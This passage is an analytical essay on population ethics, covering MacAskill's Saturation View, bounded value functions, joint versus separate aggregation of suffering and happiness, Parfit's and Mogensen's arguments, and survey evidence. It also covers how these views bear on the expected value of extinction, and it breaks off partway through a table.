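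The second reply returns to the comparison with a single life. Someone who chooses many wonderful experiences over the best one repeated makes some moments of her life worse and none better, yet her life as a whole may be better. If the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance, the same should be true of a world. But the person with the varied life lives all of it and can care about its shape, whereas nobody lives all the lives in Variety. In LessWrong's discussion of the replies, a commenter similarly said that we judge lives much more holistically than worlds. The analogy would hold if we were all, morally speaking, living one life, but MacAskill calls that a poetic way of putting it and doesn't want to rely heavily on the metaphysics.

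Another reader worried that if a billion people already live much the same comfortable life, the view could favour giving spare resources to one person, who would become the world's only tycoon. MacAskill agrees that this can happen, but only if the money changes the nature of the tycoon's life as well as its quality. If variety stays the same, inequality never makes a world better. Cases like this are a major reason he prefers to count experiences rather than whole lives. If whole lives were the basic units, the view would favour people with unusual lives over worse-off people with common ones, even when the people with unusual lives would benefit less.

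### Why a limit and not a logarithm

A logarithm would also make near-duplicates less and less valuable, but their total value could grow without limit. A reader of the newsletter asked why the view needs a hard ceiling, and suggested that the limit on brightness is "in the eye and not the territory". MacAskill doesn't address this question in his published replies, so any answer has to come from the draft.

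The draft's reason for the bound is that there is only so much terrain to light. That would explain why the number of kinds of value is limited, but not why the value of each kind is. MacAskill also has the intuition that some excellent and highly varied world is better than any number of copies of a single being. This requires a limit on each kind. A logarithm has no limit, but the difference may never matter in practice. Suppose n equally good lives of one type are worth log₂(1 + n). A world with 1,000 lives of each of 1,000 types is then worth about 9,967, and matching it would take roughly 10^3,000 copies of one life.

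Infinite worlds are a better reason for a ceiling. If value grows logarithmically with the number of copies, infinitely many copies of one joy have infinite value, and a world that also contains infinite suffering may have no defined total. If each kind of experience has a limit and the limits add up to a finite number, every world has a finite value. Adding a few lives of a very different kind then also improves a world with infinitely many copies of one joy, whereas a simple sum of wellbeing would be infinite both before and after.

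### Similar lives far away

Like any view with a ceiling on the value of the universe, the Saturation View gives up separability, but more selectively. The values of two populations add if no type of experience is within reach of both. Distant aliens and ancient Egyptians therefore matter to our choices only if their experiences resemble ones we might create. MacAskill finds this dependence natural. If perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, that would seem a good reason to create something new rather than another replica.

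With an exponential curve, a known background doesn't affect our choices if there is a single ceiling, but it can if each kind of experience has its own. Similar lives elsewhere would scale down the value of adding one kind of experience without changing the value of adding the others, so they could still change which kind we should create.

In the forum discussion of MacAskill's summary, Tobias Häberli argued that the draft understates how bad this is. He said a deep, meaningful and happy life would add almost nothing if enough similar lives existed elsewhere, and we can probably never find out whether they do. He answered the objection that this happens only with enormous numbers by saying that the Repugnant Conclusion also depends on them. That seems fair, since supporters of the Saturation View can't use such cases against total utilitarianism and then dismiss them when they count against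 their own view.

The problem gets worse if the universe is infinite and varied enough to contain every kind of experience infinitely often. Every region is then at its ceiling, and nothing we do can make the world better. MacAskill concedes that we may well live in such a universe. He prefers to solve the problem by measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, the extended number system that Ord uses for infinite values. Each region then stays infinitesimally below its ceiling, and another good life makes the world infinitesimally better. But which good life to create would still depend on how common each kind is across the whole universe. With φ(x) = x/(x + 1), if one joy is twice as common as another, an extra instance of it is worth only a quarter as much.

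### Barely good experiences

A ceiling for each type of experience doesn't rule out the Repugnant Conclusion, because a vast population of barely good lives might be varied too. The Saturation View therefore adds a condition called low-welfare confinement, which says that barely good experiences, in whatever numbers and arrangement, can't have as much total value as better ones can.

Lammens called this an ad hoc patch, since barely good lives might just as plausibly come in more varieties than excellent ones. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects more generally that the view is calibrated to its makers' moral intuitions rather than based on independent facts. MacAskill acknowledges in his draft that the distances and sizes in the space of types may only be a way to express which variety is worth having. This is a legitimate way to build a moral theory, but two people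 could then accept the whole formula and still disagree about almost every future because they map the space differently.

MacAskill also has an argument that doesn't depend on choosing a map to fit the conclusion. Some kinds of experience, such as creative insight or appreciation of the sublime, can't be barely good, and he sees no reason to think that many kinds exist only at the barely good level. The argument works for single experiences but not for whole lives. A life of great joys and almost equally great suffering can be barely worth living and still cover a lot of the space. If experiences are the basic units, enough lives like this could be better than a population of excellent ones. MacAskill accepts this and doesn't find it repugnant.

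### What happens to suffering

By default, the draft treats bad experiences as the mirror image of good ones. The badness of repeated copies of the same suffering saturates, and total value has a floor as far below zero as the ceiling is above it. MacAskill also considers versions in which suffering adds up linearly, with no floor, or saturates towards a floor further from zero than the ceiling is.

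A comparison between two hells gives one reason to make suffering saturate. In Diverse Hell, each person suffers a distinctive torture. Uniform Hell has the same number of people, all exact copies of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell. MacAskill weakly feels that Diverse Hell is worse, even though the people in it suffer slightly less on average. Some readers disagreed, including a forum user called JKM, who wrote, "I just want less suffering!" MacAskill replied that the view could have many types of good experience but only one type of bad, in which case a variety of tortures would be no worse than the same amount of uniform torture.

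His stronger reasons are that, if suffering adds up without limit, the worst futures could be astronomically worse than the best are good, and even a tiny chance of them could dominate every decision. Enough lives just barely not worth living could also outweigh any amount of bliss. These are versions of the problems the view was meant to solve. Setting the floor further from zero than the ceiling avoids these problems, but it implies that some large and diverse population of suffering lives is so bad that no amount of good could make up for it. MacAskill isn't sure whether that is a problem or an advantage.

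If suffering does saturate, more of it can count for almost nothing. Suppose one kind of torture follows the x/(x + k) curve and reaches half its limit at a million victims. The first million victims subtract 0.5 from the value of the world, but once there are a billion, another million subtract only about 0.000001. Under the same curve, one person with a new kind of joy, as good as the torture is bad, adds slightly more than that. Creating that person and another million torture victims would therefore make the world better.

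MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view. Häberli pointed out that the torture is just as bad for a victim when others have suffered it before. A commenter on LessWrong suggested that the suffering of factory-farmed animals might also count for less than people often assume, if human experiences vary more than animals' do and so cover a larger region.

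MacAskill's defence is that any view with a floor has similar implications if it ranks gambles by expected value. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or to contain an enormous amount of suffering. One option creates a barely good life if the universe is empty, and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. If there is enough existing suffering, the trillion lives subtract so little value that the view ranks this option above doing nothing. The argument applies to any view that puts a floor on the value of the whole universe. A view that instead puts a floor on the value of the difference we make would avoid the problem, because adding a trillion such lives would be equally bad whatever already existed. But such a view can favour an option that stochastic dominance rules out.

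With soft saturation and a very low floor, it would take astronomical numbers of near-copies before more suffering stopped mattering much, so the problem would arise less often. MacAskill admits that it remains in principle. His variant with only one type of bad experience would make the problem worse if that type still had a limit. Every kind of suffering would then count toward the same limit, so enough of one kind of torture would make further suffering of any other kind matter little too.

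## How goods and bads are combined

The Saturation View applies separate curves to good and bad experiences, then subtracts one result from the other. The running example subtracts first, then applies its curve to the difference. Anyone who thinks value has a ceiling must pick one of these methods or find a third, and the choice affects the value of almost every large future that contains some suffering.

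Let g be the amount of good in a future and b the amount of bad, both measured in star systems. A bad star system contains as much misery as common-sense utopia contains happiness. For a value function f:

- Joint aggregation gives the future a value of f(g − b).
- Separate aggregation gives it a value of f(g) + f(−b). The second term is negative, so this is also a subtraction.

Forethought compares a future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with a future that has 5 units of good and nothing bad. The running example's curves give these values:

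| Future | Joint | Separate, with a floor | Separate, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 good, 1 bad | 0.998 | 0.499 | 0.306 |
| 5 good, 0 bad | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.969 |

The mixed future is better under joint aggregation, where the bad system cancels the last of the ten good ones, which added only about 0.001. It is worse under separate aggregation, where the bad system falls at the steep end of its own curve and subtracts 0.5, or 0.693 if there is no floor.

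The same thing happens with any curve that flattens out and has a floor mirroring its ceiling. Taking b units off the top of a large pile of goods costs less than the first b units added, so joint aggregation is always more generous to a mixed future in which the goods outweigh the bads. (The essay's main text gets this condition the wrong way round, but Forethought's footnote has it right.)

Forethought finds separate aggregation more natural. People put a ceiling on goods because a hundredth utopia seems to add little to the first 99, but that is no reason to think misery matters less when many people elsewhere are happy. Under joint aggregation it does matter less, so one bad star system lowers total value by 0.5 in an otherwise empty universe but by only 0.001 in a universe with ten utopias.

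Joint aggregation keeps the exchange rate between good and bad constant, so if one good system makes up for one bad system at a small scale, it does so at every scale. Under separate aggregation, by contrast, a civilisation with ten utopias should refuse a million more if a single bad star system comes with them. The bad system would lower the value from 0.999 to 0.5, and no number of extra utopias could prevent that.

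### One part in 10^22

The gap between the methods is widest for futures that fill the accessible universe. Here are two of them:

| Future | Linear | Joint | Separate, with a floor | Separate, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 systems settled, one of them bad | just under 1 | just under 1 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 60% of resources to goods, 40% to bads | 0.2 | just under 1 | about 0 | −2.8 × 10^21 |

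The 0.5 in the first row is rounded up from slightly less, so the future isn't mostly great. This result doesn't depend on the exact curve. If common-sense utopia is at least halfway to the ceiling, and the floor mirrors the ceiling, then an equal amount of bad is at least halfway to the floor. Even a universe containing every possible good would then lose at least half its value to one bad star system.

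To show how small this share is, Forethought compares it with world spending. One part in 10^22 of global wealth, which the essay puts at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent. (The essay says less than a ten-millionth of a cent, probably a slip for a dollar.)

The result is less silly than the comparison makes it look. One bad star system has a hundred billion people in it at any time, more than ten times the number now alive, and they are as badly off as the inhabitants of utopia are well off. It is reasonable to call a future with that much misery seriously flawed. But it is hard to believe that the flaw cancels half the value of everything else, leaving the future no better than a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction.

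Separate aggregation has this implication even though it weighs goods and bads equally. The value of goods nearly reaches its upper bound within the first ten star systems, so goods added later cannot offset a loss. Bads have their own curve, which is steepest at the start, so the first bad system reduces total value by as much in a full universe as in an empty one. Total value therefore depends on the absolute amount of bad, not its share. A civilisation of any size must contain less than one bad star system to be mostly great, and less than about 0.15 to be worth more than 0.9.

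Forethought adds that an even smaller quantity of bads is enough if the floor is deeper than the ceiling is high, or if there is no floor. In the running example, removing the floor lowers the limit only from one star system to 0.72. The limit falls much further, to about 0.07, if every bad also counts ten times as much. Removing the floor matters more past the limit. Without a floor, a future in which the goods outweigh the bads becomes worse than extinction at about 1.4 bad systems, whereas with the mirrored floor it never does.

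Under separate aggregation, growth can also lower a civilisation's value. Suppose 0.1% of whatever a civilisation settles goes bad. With the mirrored floor, its value is about 0.99 at ten star systems, 0.5 at a thousand and 0.001 at ten thousand. The value peaks at around ten systems because further expansion adds almost no value from goods but keeps adding bads. With joint aggregation, the value rises steadily towards 1 as the civilisation grows.

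If the ceiling were higher than the floor is deep, goods and bads would not cancel out in the largest futures, but Forethought calls such views entirely implausible. On these views, a mixture of goods and bads that is terrible in small amounts can become excellent in large ones. Suppose the ceiling is 2 and the floor is −1, and a civilisation creates ten bad star systems for every good one. With a tenth of a good system and one bad one, its value is −0.37. With one good and ten bad, its value is back to about zero, and with ten good and a hundred bad, it is nearly 1.

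### When goods and bads nearly cancel

Joint aggregation avoids all of this, but Forethought raises a different objection, which it calls scale-tipping. A future might contain a million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of happiness, about 10^18 star systems in all. If one unit of good makes up for one unit of bad, they cancel, and the future is exactly as good as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one more star would raise the future's value to 0.5, and adding ten would raise it to 0.999. It seems strange that such a small change could take a future from no better than extinction to nearly as good as possible.

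A defender can reply that one utopia makes the same difference in an empty universe, which anyone whose value function has a low ceiling already accepts. If the happy galaxies really make up for the miserable ones, adding a utopia to both should be like adding it to nothing. So people who find scale-tipping absurd may really be doubting that happiness in one galaxy can cancel misery in another. That doubt also applies to the linear view, because it too makes the two million galaxies exactly as good as extinction, although on that view one more utopia adds only 10^-22.

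Near-perfect cancellation would also be extremely unlikely. If the balance were equally likely to fall anywhere between 10^22 bad systems and 10^22 good ones, it would have about a one in 10^21 chance of landing within ten systems of zero.

The 60–40 future is a better reason to reject joint aggregation, because it involves no coincidence. It contains 4 × 10^21 star systems of misery, yet its score is so close to 1 that almost nothing is left to gain. If the civilisation could turn all of those systems into utopias at a one-in-10^30 risk of extinction, the joint method would rank doing nothing above taking that risk. Forethought mentions this tolerance for bads only to explain why joint views are easygoing.

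### Which views are easygoing

Combining these results with its earlier arguments about scale, Forethought classifies the main views as follows:

| View | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Fussy | Most resources must go to something close to the best use |
| Ceiling on the value of the universe | Fussy | Nearly linear over the small part humanity can affect |
| High ceiling on the difference humanity makes | Fussy | Nearly linear over everything within reach |
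| Low ceiling on that difference, separate aggregation | Fussy | One bad star system is too many |
| Low ceiling on that difference, joint aggregation | Easygoing | Goods only need to outweigh bads by about one star system |

The second row holds only for some curves, since a value function that approaches its ceiling exponentially doesn't become linear when applied to a universe known to be good. Forethought stresses that the last row is narrow. To fit it, a view must have a low bound, apply that bound to the difference humanity makes, and aggregate goods and bads jointly. Such a view faces scale-tipping and the violations of stochastic dominance that come with difference-making bounds, and it may favour extinction if bads have no floor. The essay concludes that the correct view is unlikely to be easygoing.

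However, the number of fussy rows in a table doesn't indicate how plausible each row is. Someone who is very confident that common-sense utopia has most of the possible value has ruled out the first and third rows, so the main question left for them is how to combine goods and bads.

#### Suffering in utopia

Common-sense utopia still contains some bads. Its people are free only from "unnecessary suffering", and animals and non-biological beings still suffer a little. This small amount of suffering makes the case against separate aggregation stronger.

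Suppose the bads in one utopia amount to a millionth of its goods. On separate aggregation, that utopia alone scores almost exactly 0.5. But if there were utopias like this around all 10^22 stars, their total bads would equal the goods of 10^16 of them. The collection's value would be about zero with a mirrored floor and about −7 × 10^15 without one. For the collection to be mostly great, the bads in each utopia would have to be less than one part in 10^22 of its goods. For a society of a hundred billion people, that limit is about a thirtieth of a second of one person's misery per century.

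The argument does depend on the future being big. In the example just given, any civilisation with from two to nearly a million star systems scores above 0.5. If there is a 5% chance that humanity survives, stays small and builds something like common-sense utopia, a separate view isn't fussy by Forethought's 1% standard. The essay says that widespread settlement of other star systems looks "feasible, and even likely" given survival. That is probably right, but it is far from enough to show that small and good futures have less than a 1% chance.

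In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a question-and-answer session about Forethought's essays, Moorhouse described someone who might think the future is great as long as their own "neck of the woods" is how they want it and the rest contains nothing morally repugnant. They might also expect to secure this by trading with people who have other values. Moorhouse thinks such views are less tenable than they first appear but "not totally doomed". Much like someone who aggregates goods and bads separately, a person with this view is easily satisfied about goods but demanding about bads. Their optimism depends on how much suffering people in the future will want to cause or allow, which the shape of a value function doesn't determine.

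#### A ceiling of middling height

Forethought considers whether a view that aggregates goods and bads separately could tolerate more bads if its ceiling were higher. It objects that raising the ceiling brings the view closer to linear, and that a high ceiling no longer fits the intuition about common-sense utopia.

The first part of this reply has a gap. Suppose both curves are stretched so that they get halfway to their limits at 10^21 star systems, a tenth of what is accessible. A civilisation that fills the universe with 95% good and 5% bad scores about 0.71. A civilisation with no bads needs to use only a tenth of the accessible resources to be mostly great, while a linear view requires half. So on this view a future needs less scale than on a linear view, and it can contain far more bad than on a view with a low ceiling.

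A future must still use resources efficiently to score well. If likely uses of resources produce a thousandth as much value as the best use, a universe full of them scores less than 0.01. The second part of Forethought's reply is also hard to answer. Common-sense utopia is worth about 7 × 10^-22 on these curves, so anyone who adopted a ceiling to fit the intuition about utopia would have no reason to choose this one.

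### Rules in between

A natural compromise is to net goods against bads within some unit, such as a life or a star system, and then aggregate the good units and the bad units separately. A headache in a happy life would then make that life slightly less good, and only units that are bad overall would count as bads.

Netting goods against bads within each life removes the absurd limit of a thirtieth of a second, because most suffering in a utopia would occur in lives that are good overall. But the underlying problem remains. If one life in 10^22 is as bad as the others are good, the bad lives again add up to one star system's worth, and the future's value is again 0.5. Animals with short and painful lives would also count against the future.

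Netting goods against bads within each star system can give mixed futures higher scores, but it makes the result depend on where people live. If every system has 60% goods and 40% bads, every system is good on balance, and the future scores just under 1. If 60% of the systems are wholly good and 40% are wholly bad, the score is about zero with a mirrored floor, even though the two futures could contain exactly the same lives. A new form of scale-tipping also occurs when goods and bads cancel exactly within each system, because one additional utopia then raises the total from 0 to 0.5.

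The forum user OscarD made a related point in a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* by MacAskill and finm (2025), a summary of the essay (finm is Moorhouse's username). He found separate aggregation implausible partly because it is unclear whether to aggregate over moments, whole lives, galaxies or something else. The choice can greatly affect how good a future looks. For example, a life might contain 100 units of joy and 99 of suffering. If we aggregate over lives, it contributes 1 unit of good and no bad, and enough such lives approach the ceiling. If we aggregate over moments, it contributes 100 units of good and 99 of bad, and a universe full of such lives is worth about as much as an empty one, or far less if there is no floor.

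The same question arises in MacAskill's Forethought draft on the Saturation View. The theory could count experiences or whole lives, and the draft also mentions a two-stage option, which would apply the theory first within each life and then across lives.

The symmetric form of the Saturation View escapes the one-part-in-10^22 result because it aggregates separately within each region of the space of experiences. One kind of misery can therefore never subtract more than its region's limit, and even a century of highly varied misery in one star system would include only a tiny fraction of the possible kinds. But the Saturation View is fussy about variety instead, so it is not a counterexample to Forethought's conclusion.

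#### Average wellbeing times a function of numbers

OscarD also proposed another rule that, like Ng's variable-value view, multiplies average wellbeing by a function of population size that flattens out. Under OscarD's rule, however, negative worlds get worse in proportion to their size. MacAskill pointed out the link to Ng and agreed that the rule avoids scale-tipping, which he called "neat".

The rule does remarkably well on the cases above. Measure population in inhabited star systems, n, and let the function be 1 − 2^(−n). Let average wellbeing run from 1 in a good system to −1 in a bad one:

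| Future | Value |
|---|---|
| One common-sense utopia | 0.5 |
| 10^22 systems, one of them bad | just under 1 |
| 60% good, 40% bad | 0.2 |
| Two million galaxies that cancel, plus one utopia | about 10^-18 |

All four values are close to what many people would say before doing any philosophy. MacAskill objected that the rule would be linear in practice unless it applied to the difference humanity makes. He also objected that it violates separability and probably makes near-term extinction look very good in expectation, and he wasn't sure it differed much from the essay's joint views. OscarD accepted the objections and said they were part of why he favours total utilitarianism.

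OscarD's rule differs greatly from the essay's joint method on the 60–40 future, which the joint method scores just under 1. The joint method also lets a civilisation compensate for mediocre lives by creating more of them, while under OscarD's rule numbers can't make up for quality. If the best feasible future has an average wellbeing ten times that of common-sense utopia, then OscarD's rule values a universe full of common-sense utopias at only 0.1, and a single one at 0.05. The rule is therefore easygoing about scale and small amounts of suffering, but fussy if the best possible lives are far better than the likely ones.

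It also avoids only half of the scale-tipping problem. If we remove ten utopias from the two million galaxies that cancel exactly, instead of adding one, the average becomes very slightly negative, so the world counts as negative and its value depends on its total wellbeing. With the running example's slope, that value is −6.93. Making up for a 13% risk of this world would take about an 87% chance of the best feasible future, even though this world differs by only one part in 10^17 from one exactly as good as extinction.

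## A ceiling on good with no floor under bad

Under OscarD's rule, the value of good worlds approaches a limit, while bad worlds keep getting worse in proportion to their size. The third function in the running example does the same. This fits the common judgements that a hundredth utopia adds little to the first 99 and that a hundredth hell is about as terrible as the first. But it also means that a tiny chance of the worst possible future can outweigh a near certainty of the best one, which can make humanity's survival bad in expectation.

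### A hell ten times as large

Forethought's 2026 paper on existential risk tests the idea of a floor with a future it calls common-sense infernotopia, in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Suppose this future is coming, and only using a powerful new technology can change it. With probability p, the technology ends civilisation painlessly before the suffering starts. Otherwise, it makes the infernotopia ten times as large.

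If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only when p is above 0.9. (The paper gives "less than 0.1", but that is the limit for the chance of the larger hell.) With a floor, the threshold can be far lower. Suppose the infernotopia is as bad as ten common-sense utopias are good. On the ceiling-and-floor function it scores −0.999, and the larger version scores almost exactly −1. The technology is then worth using even if p is only one in a thousand, although it will almost certainly multiply the number of victims by ten.

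Forethought doesn't think the right value of p is obvious, but finds 0.9 fairly plausible. It adds that someone could make any infernotopia twice as bad by making it much bigger, which would be impossible if badness had a floor.

Near a floor, extra suffering barely lowers the value under separate aggregation, a problem the Saturation View shares. Forethought objected in a 2025 essay that such a view could accept any amount of misery for a small amount of good. If 20 star systems were bad and the rest were empty, filling the rest with misery would lower the value by less than a millionth, and about 140,000 happy people would more than make up for that.

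Joint aggregation leads to reckless gambles instead. The essay's example is a 50–50 chance of cancelling out the existing bads or adding vastly more of them. With 20 bad star systems and the running example's curve, even a one-in-a-million chance of cancelling them would justify the risk.

These cases are strong evidence against a low floor, but weaker evidence that badness grows in proportion to scale. Suppose instead that b star systems of misery have a badness of ½ log₂(1 + b). One bad star system still subtracts 0.5, ten are about 3.5 times as bad as one, and a big enough expansion can always double the badness. This function has no floor, but it gives the worst feasible future a value of only about −37, compared with −7 × 10^21 under the running example's linear function.

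### Parfit's Absurd Conclusion

Parfit thought that badness doesn't level off, and that one more person in extreme agony is equally bad however many others there are. He imagined a hell where ten innocent people suffer great agony for fifty years, and another where ten million people suffer just as intensely for fifty years minus a day. If extra suffering matters less and less until it stops mattering, the millions of extra victims might count for almost nothing. Parfit found this much harder to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion.

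Parfit therefore tried combining a limit on the value of happiness in any one period with no limit on the badness of suffering. But once the value of happiness has reached its limit, extra lives that are good overall but contain some intense suffering add to the total suffering and add no further value. A large enough population of people far better off than we are would then be worse than ten billion people living as we do now. Parfit called this the Ridiculous Conclusion.

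To avoid it, he suggested counting suffering without limit only when it occurs in lives not worth living. Pain in an extra life that is good overall would then not make the world worse, though less pain in that life would still be better.

Parfit imagined an enormous population in which one person in every ten billion has a disease that makes life not worth living, while almost everyone else has a far better life than most people today. If all these people live in the same century, the value of the happy lives quickly reaches its limit, but the badness of the unlucky lives keeps growing and can outweigh it. If each group of ten billion lives in a different century, the limit applies to each century separately, and every century is good overall.

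Suppose ten billion good lives are enough to reach a century's limit of 1, and each unlucky life subtracts 0.001. A group of ten billion good lives and one unlucky life is then worth 0.999. A million such groups are worth 999,000 if each lives in a separate century, but −999 if they all share one. This is the Absurd Conclusion, in which the same lives are collectively wonderful or terrible depending only on their dates.

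Parfit blamed the asymmetry. He couldn't believe that the badness of suffering has a limit, so he gave up the limit on the value of happiness. His remaining ways to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion had a milder version of the same problem. One was that lives add value only if their quality is above a certain level. On this view, a future with ten billion decent lives just below that level for each wretched one would be worse than a future with no people.

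A single limit on all of history avoids the odd dependence on dates, since it treats a crowded century and a long sequence of centuries alike. Whether both are good depends on how the view combines goods and bads. With joint aggregation, the happy lives easily outweigh one wretched life in ten billion. With separate aggregation and no floor, both histories are worse than extinction once the population is large enough. If each unlucky life is as bad as a life in common-sense utopia is good, this happens at about 14 billion star systems' worth of people, or roughly 3% of an average galaxy.

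### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives an even stronger priority for suffering without putting any ceiling on good. The conclusion is that some life is so terrible that adding even one like it makes the world worse, no matter how many excellent lives come with it. Mogensen calls this lexical threshold negative utilitarianism. Two substantive premises lead to it:

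- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- For any group of good lives, enough lives that are not worth living, however mildly bad, would outweigh it.

The proof also assumes completeness, transitivity and separability. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than some number k of mildly bad ones. By separability, n tortured lives would then be no worse than nk mildly bad ones, for any n. For large enough n, this contradicts the premise about tortured lives, so a single tortured life must be worse than any number of mildly bad ones. Now take any group of good lives. Some number of mildly bad lives outweighs it, and one tortured life is worse than all of those, so one tortured life outweighs the whole group.

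Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion. The main problem is that it seems to favour extinction, because the future will almost certainly contain at least one such life. A defender could avoid this by setting the threshold at suffering so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever experience it. Requiring a large number of tortured lives helps less than it might seem to. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10^28 expected future people, so even a threshold of ten billion tortured lives would be met if one person in 10^18 were tortured.

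Anyone who puts a ceiling on value has already given up separability, so this proof doesn't apply to them. But if they aggregate good and bad separately and put no floor under the bad, they face a similar result: in the running example, about 1.4 bad star systems outweigh any amount of good. This result depends on the number of victims rather than, as in Mogensen's argument, on how badly one of them suffers.

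A view with a floor can reject the premise about mildly bad lives. Suppose the universe already contains one bad star system, and goods and bads aggregate separately. Two new utopias add 0.75, while further misery can subtract at most another 0.5, so the utopias would justify any number of additional miserable lives, including lives of torture. Mogensen considers a more selective way to reject the premise, which would still count torture fully. On this view, the best human lives contain deep goods, such as autonomy or meaning, that no number of trivial harms can outweigh.

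This premise could affect whether the world is good on balance today. Most beings with welfare are animals, many of which die soon after birth. There are about 10,000 trillion ants, and American farms raised nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007. If such lives are bad, many may be only slightly bad. But there are so many that they could still outweigh everything good if mild harms add up without limit.

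Some people think Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas shows that no amount of happiness can make up for terrible suffering. In the story, a city's happiness depends on keeping one child in squalor. Mogensen thinks the story moves us because it is wrong to use the child this way. He asks us to imagine instead that the child lives in a distant country and isn't the source of the city's happiness, but that rescuing the child would destroy the city. In this version, he no longer has the intuition that the city's happiness isn't worth the child's suffering.

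### How people weigh happy and unhappy lives

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked Americans recruited online what percentage of people in a world of 1,000 would have to be happy, with the rest unhappy, for it to be better that the world exists than that it doesn't. In one experiment, with 474 participants after exclusions, the happy people felt as if they were falling in love and the unhappy people felt as if they were being tortured. Another, with 356 participants, used a scale from −100 to 100 and varied the intensity of both feelings. In a third, the researchers told 278 participants that mild happiness and mild suffering were exactly equally intense.

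| Happiness | Suffering | Average share who must be happy |
|---|---|---|
| Like falling in love | Like torture | 76% |
| Extreme (+100) | Extreme (−100) | 72% |
| Mild (+1) | Extreme (−100) | 82% |
| Extreme (+100) | Mild (−1) | 62% |
| Mild (+1) | Mild (−1) | 65% |
| Mild, equally intense | Mild, equally intense | 62% |

The last row is the best evidence that people give suffering extra moral weight, because the other rows could partly reflect a belief that torture is more intense than love. The extra weight is modest, since 62% is about 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one. The most common answer in that experiment was 51%, and 37% of participants said 50% or 51%. Participants in the first and third experiments gave almost the same answers when they considered the share of time within each life instead of the share of people.

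The asymmetry disappeared when 157 people judged adding one person to a world of a million people with neutral lives. On a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 on average and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08, almost equally far from the midpoint. So participants did not share many philosophers' view that creating an unhappy person is bad but creating a happy one is neutral. That view could have helped to explain why value should have a ceiling but no floor.

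People give far more lopsided answers to other questions. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports another survey by Caviola's group, in which people on average wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. A few extreme answers can greatly affect an average ratio. If nine people say 2 to 1 and one says 1,000 to 1, the average is over 100 to 1. People may also be more reluctant to create a world containing suffering than to judge such a world good overall.

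We can't tell from any of these ratios whether badness has a floor. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness on an otherwise linear view, the worst future might be worth −3 when the best is worth 1. Even a ratio of 100 to 1 would put it at −100. To find out whether people think badness levels off, researchers would need to ask about worlds of very different sizes.

An earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, described by Caviola and colleagues, comes closer. Sixty-nine percent of respondents preferred a smaller population of bad lives to a larger one, but only 46% preferred a larger population of excellent lives to a smaller one. People may care more consistently about numbers when lives are bad, though worries about overpopulation probably affected the answers. The survey also didn't measure how much worse respondents thought the larger population was.

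People's judgements about miserable worlds are not very stable either. In other experiments by Caviola and colleagues, participants thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average welfare. Prompting them to reflect strengthened their preference for the world with the better total. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 Population ethical intuitions*, Reinstein summarises two expert evaluations of the work and calls it a strong start, but he wants follow-up studies before anyone is reasonably confident about what people in general think. The experiments support giving suffering some extra weight, but they don't help much in choosing between a deep floor and no floor.

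### Why the worst futures dominate

In the running example, the best feasible future is worth 1. If all 10^22 accessible star systems are as bad as common-sense utopia is good, the future is worth −0.693 × 10^22, or about −7 × 10^21. (Resources devoted to producing misery could do even worse, so this isn't really the lowest possible score.) Suppose humanity will reach the worst future with probability p and the best one otherwise. Survival is then exactly as good as extinction when

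(1 − p) × 1 − p × L = 0, so p = 1/(1 + L),

where −L is the value of the worst future. With L at 6.93 × 10^21, the break-even probability is about 1.4 × 10^-22, which is less than the chance that a fair coin lands heads 72 times in a row. At any higher probability, extinction is better, even if the best feasible future is otherwise guaranteed.

Now suppose that the chance of the best future is 70%, the chance of extinction is 20% and the chance of the worst future is 10%:

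| View | Worst future | Break-even chance of the worst | Value of the 70–20–10 gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| Ceiling and floor | −1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| Ceiling, logarithmic badness | −37 | 2.7% | −3 |
| Ceiling without floor | −7 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^-22 | −7 × 10^20 |

The linear and doubly bounded views agree here because the gamble includes only extinction and the two extremes. If value has an upper bound but no lower bound, reducing the chance of the worst future to one in a billion still leaves the gamble worth about −7 × 10^12. Nobody could reasonably be confident that the chance is below one in 10^22, because some people might create misery on purpose, for example to carry out a threat, and others might create it through indifference.

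Futures less bad than the worst one also give this result. If the bads outweigh the goods by one average galaxy's worth, the future is worth about −3.5 × 10^11, so a one-in-350-billion chance of it is enough to outweigh the best future. The problem is much milder if humanity stays small. A future with ten star systems' worth of net misery is worth −6.93, so its break-even chance is about 13%.

Good futures hardly matter to someone who holds this view and ranks gambles by expected value. Reducing the chance of the worst future by one in 10^20 would be worth about 69 times as much as replacing certain extinction with a guarantee of the best feasible future. Making terrible futures smaller would also be extremely valuable. If the worst future has a one-in-a-million chance, reducing its misery by 1% would be worth about 7 × 10^13 times as much as that guarantee.

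### Can the view avoid favouring extinction?

Many people will think the view's conclusion about extinction refutes it. Forethought finds it strange that the most plausible easygoing view looks unusually likely to favour extinction. Someone with strong convictions about suffering may be willing to accept that conclusion, but it is much harder to accept for anyone who wanted a ceiling to protect common-sense utopia from reckless gambles.

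Suppose such a utopia is guaranteed except for a one-in-10^22 chance that it eventually turns into the worst feasible future. Its expected value is about 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so extinction would be better. The ceiling was supposed to stop a 0.001% chance of something wonderful from outweighing a guaranteed utopia, but without a floor, a 10^17 times smaller chance of the worst future outweighs that utopia.

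Raising the ceiling helps only if utopia becomes less valuable. Stretch the curve so that it reaches half its height at h star systems, and let the straight line below zero keep the same slope as the curve at zero:

| Halfway point (h) | Common-sense utopia | Worst future | Break-even chance |
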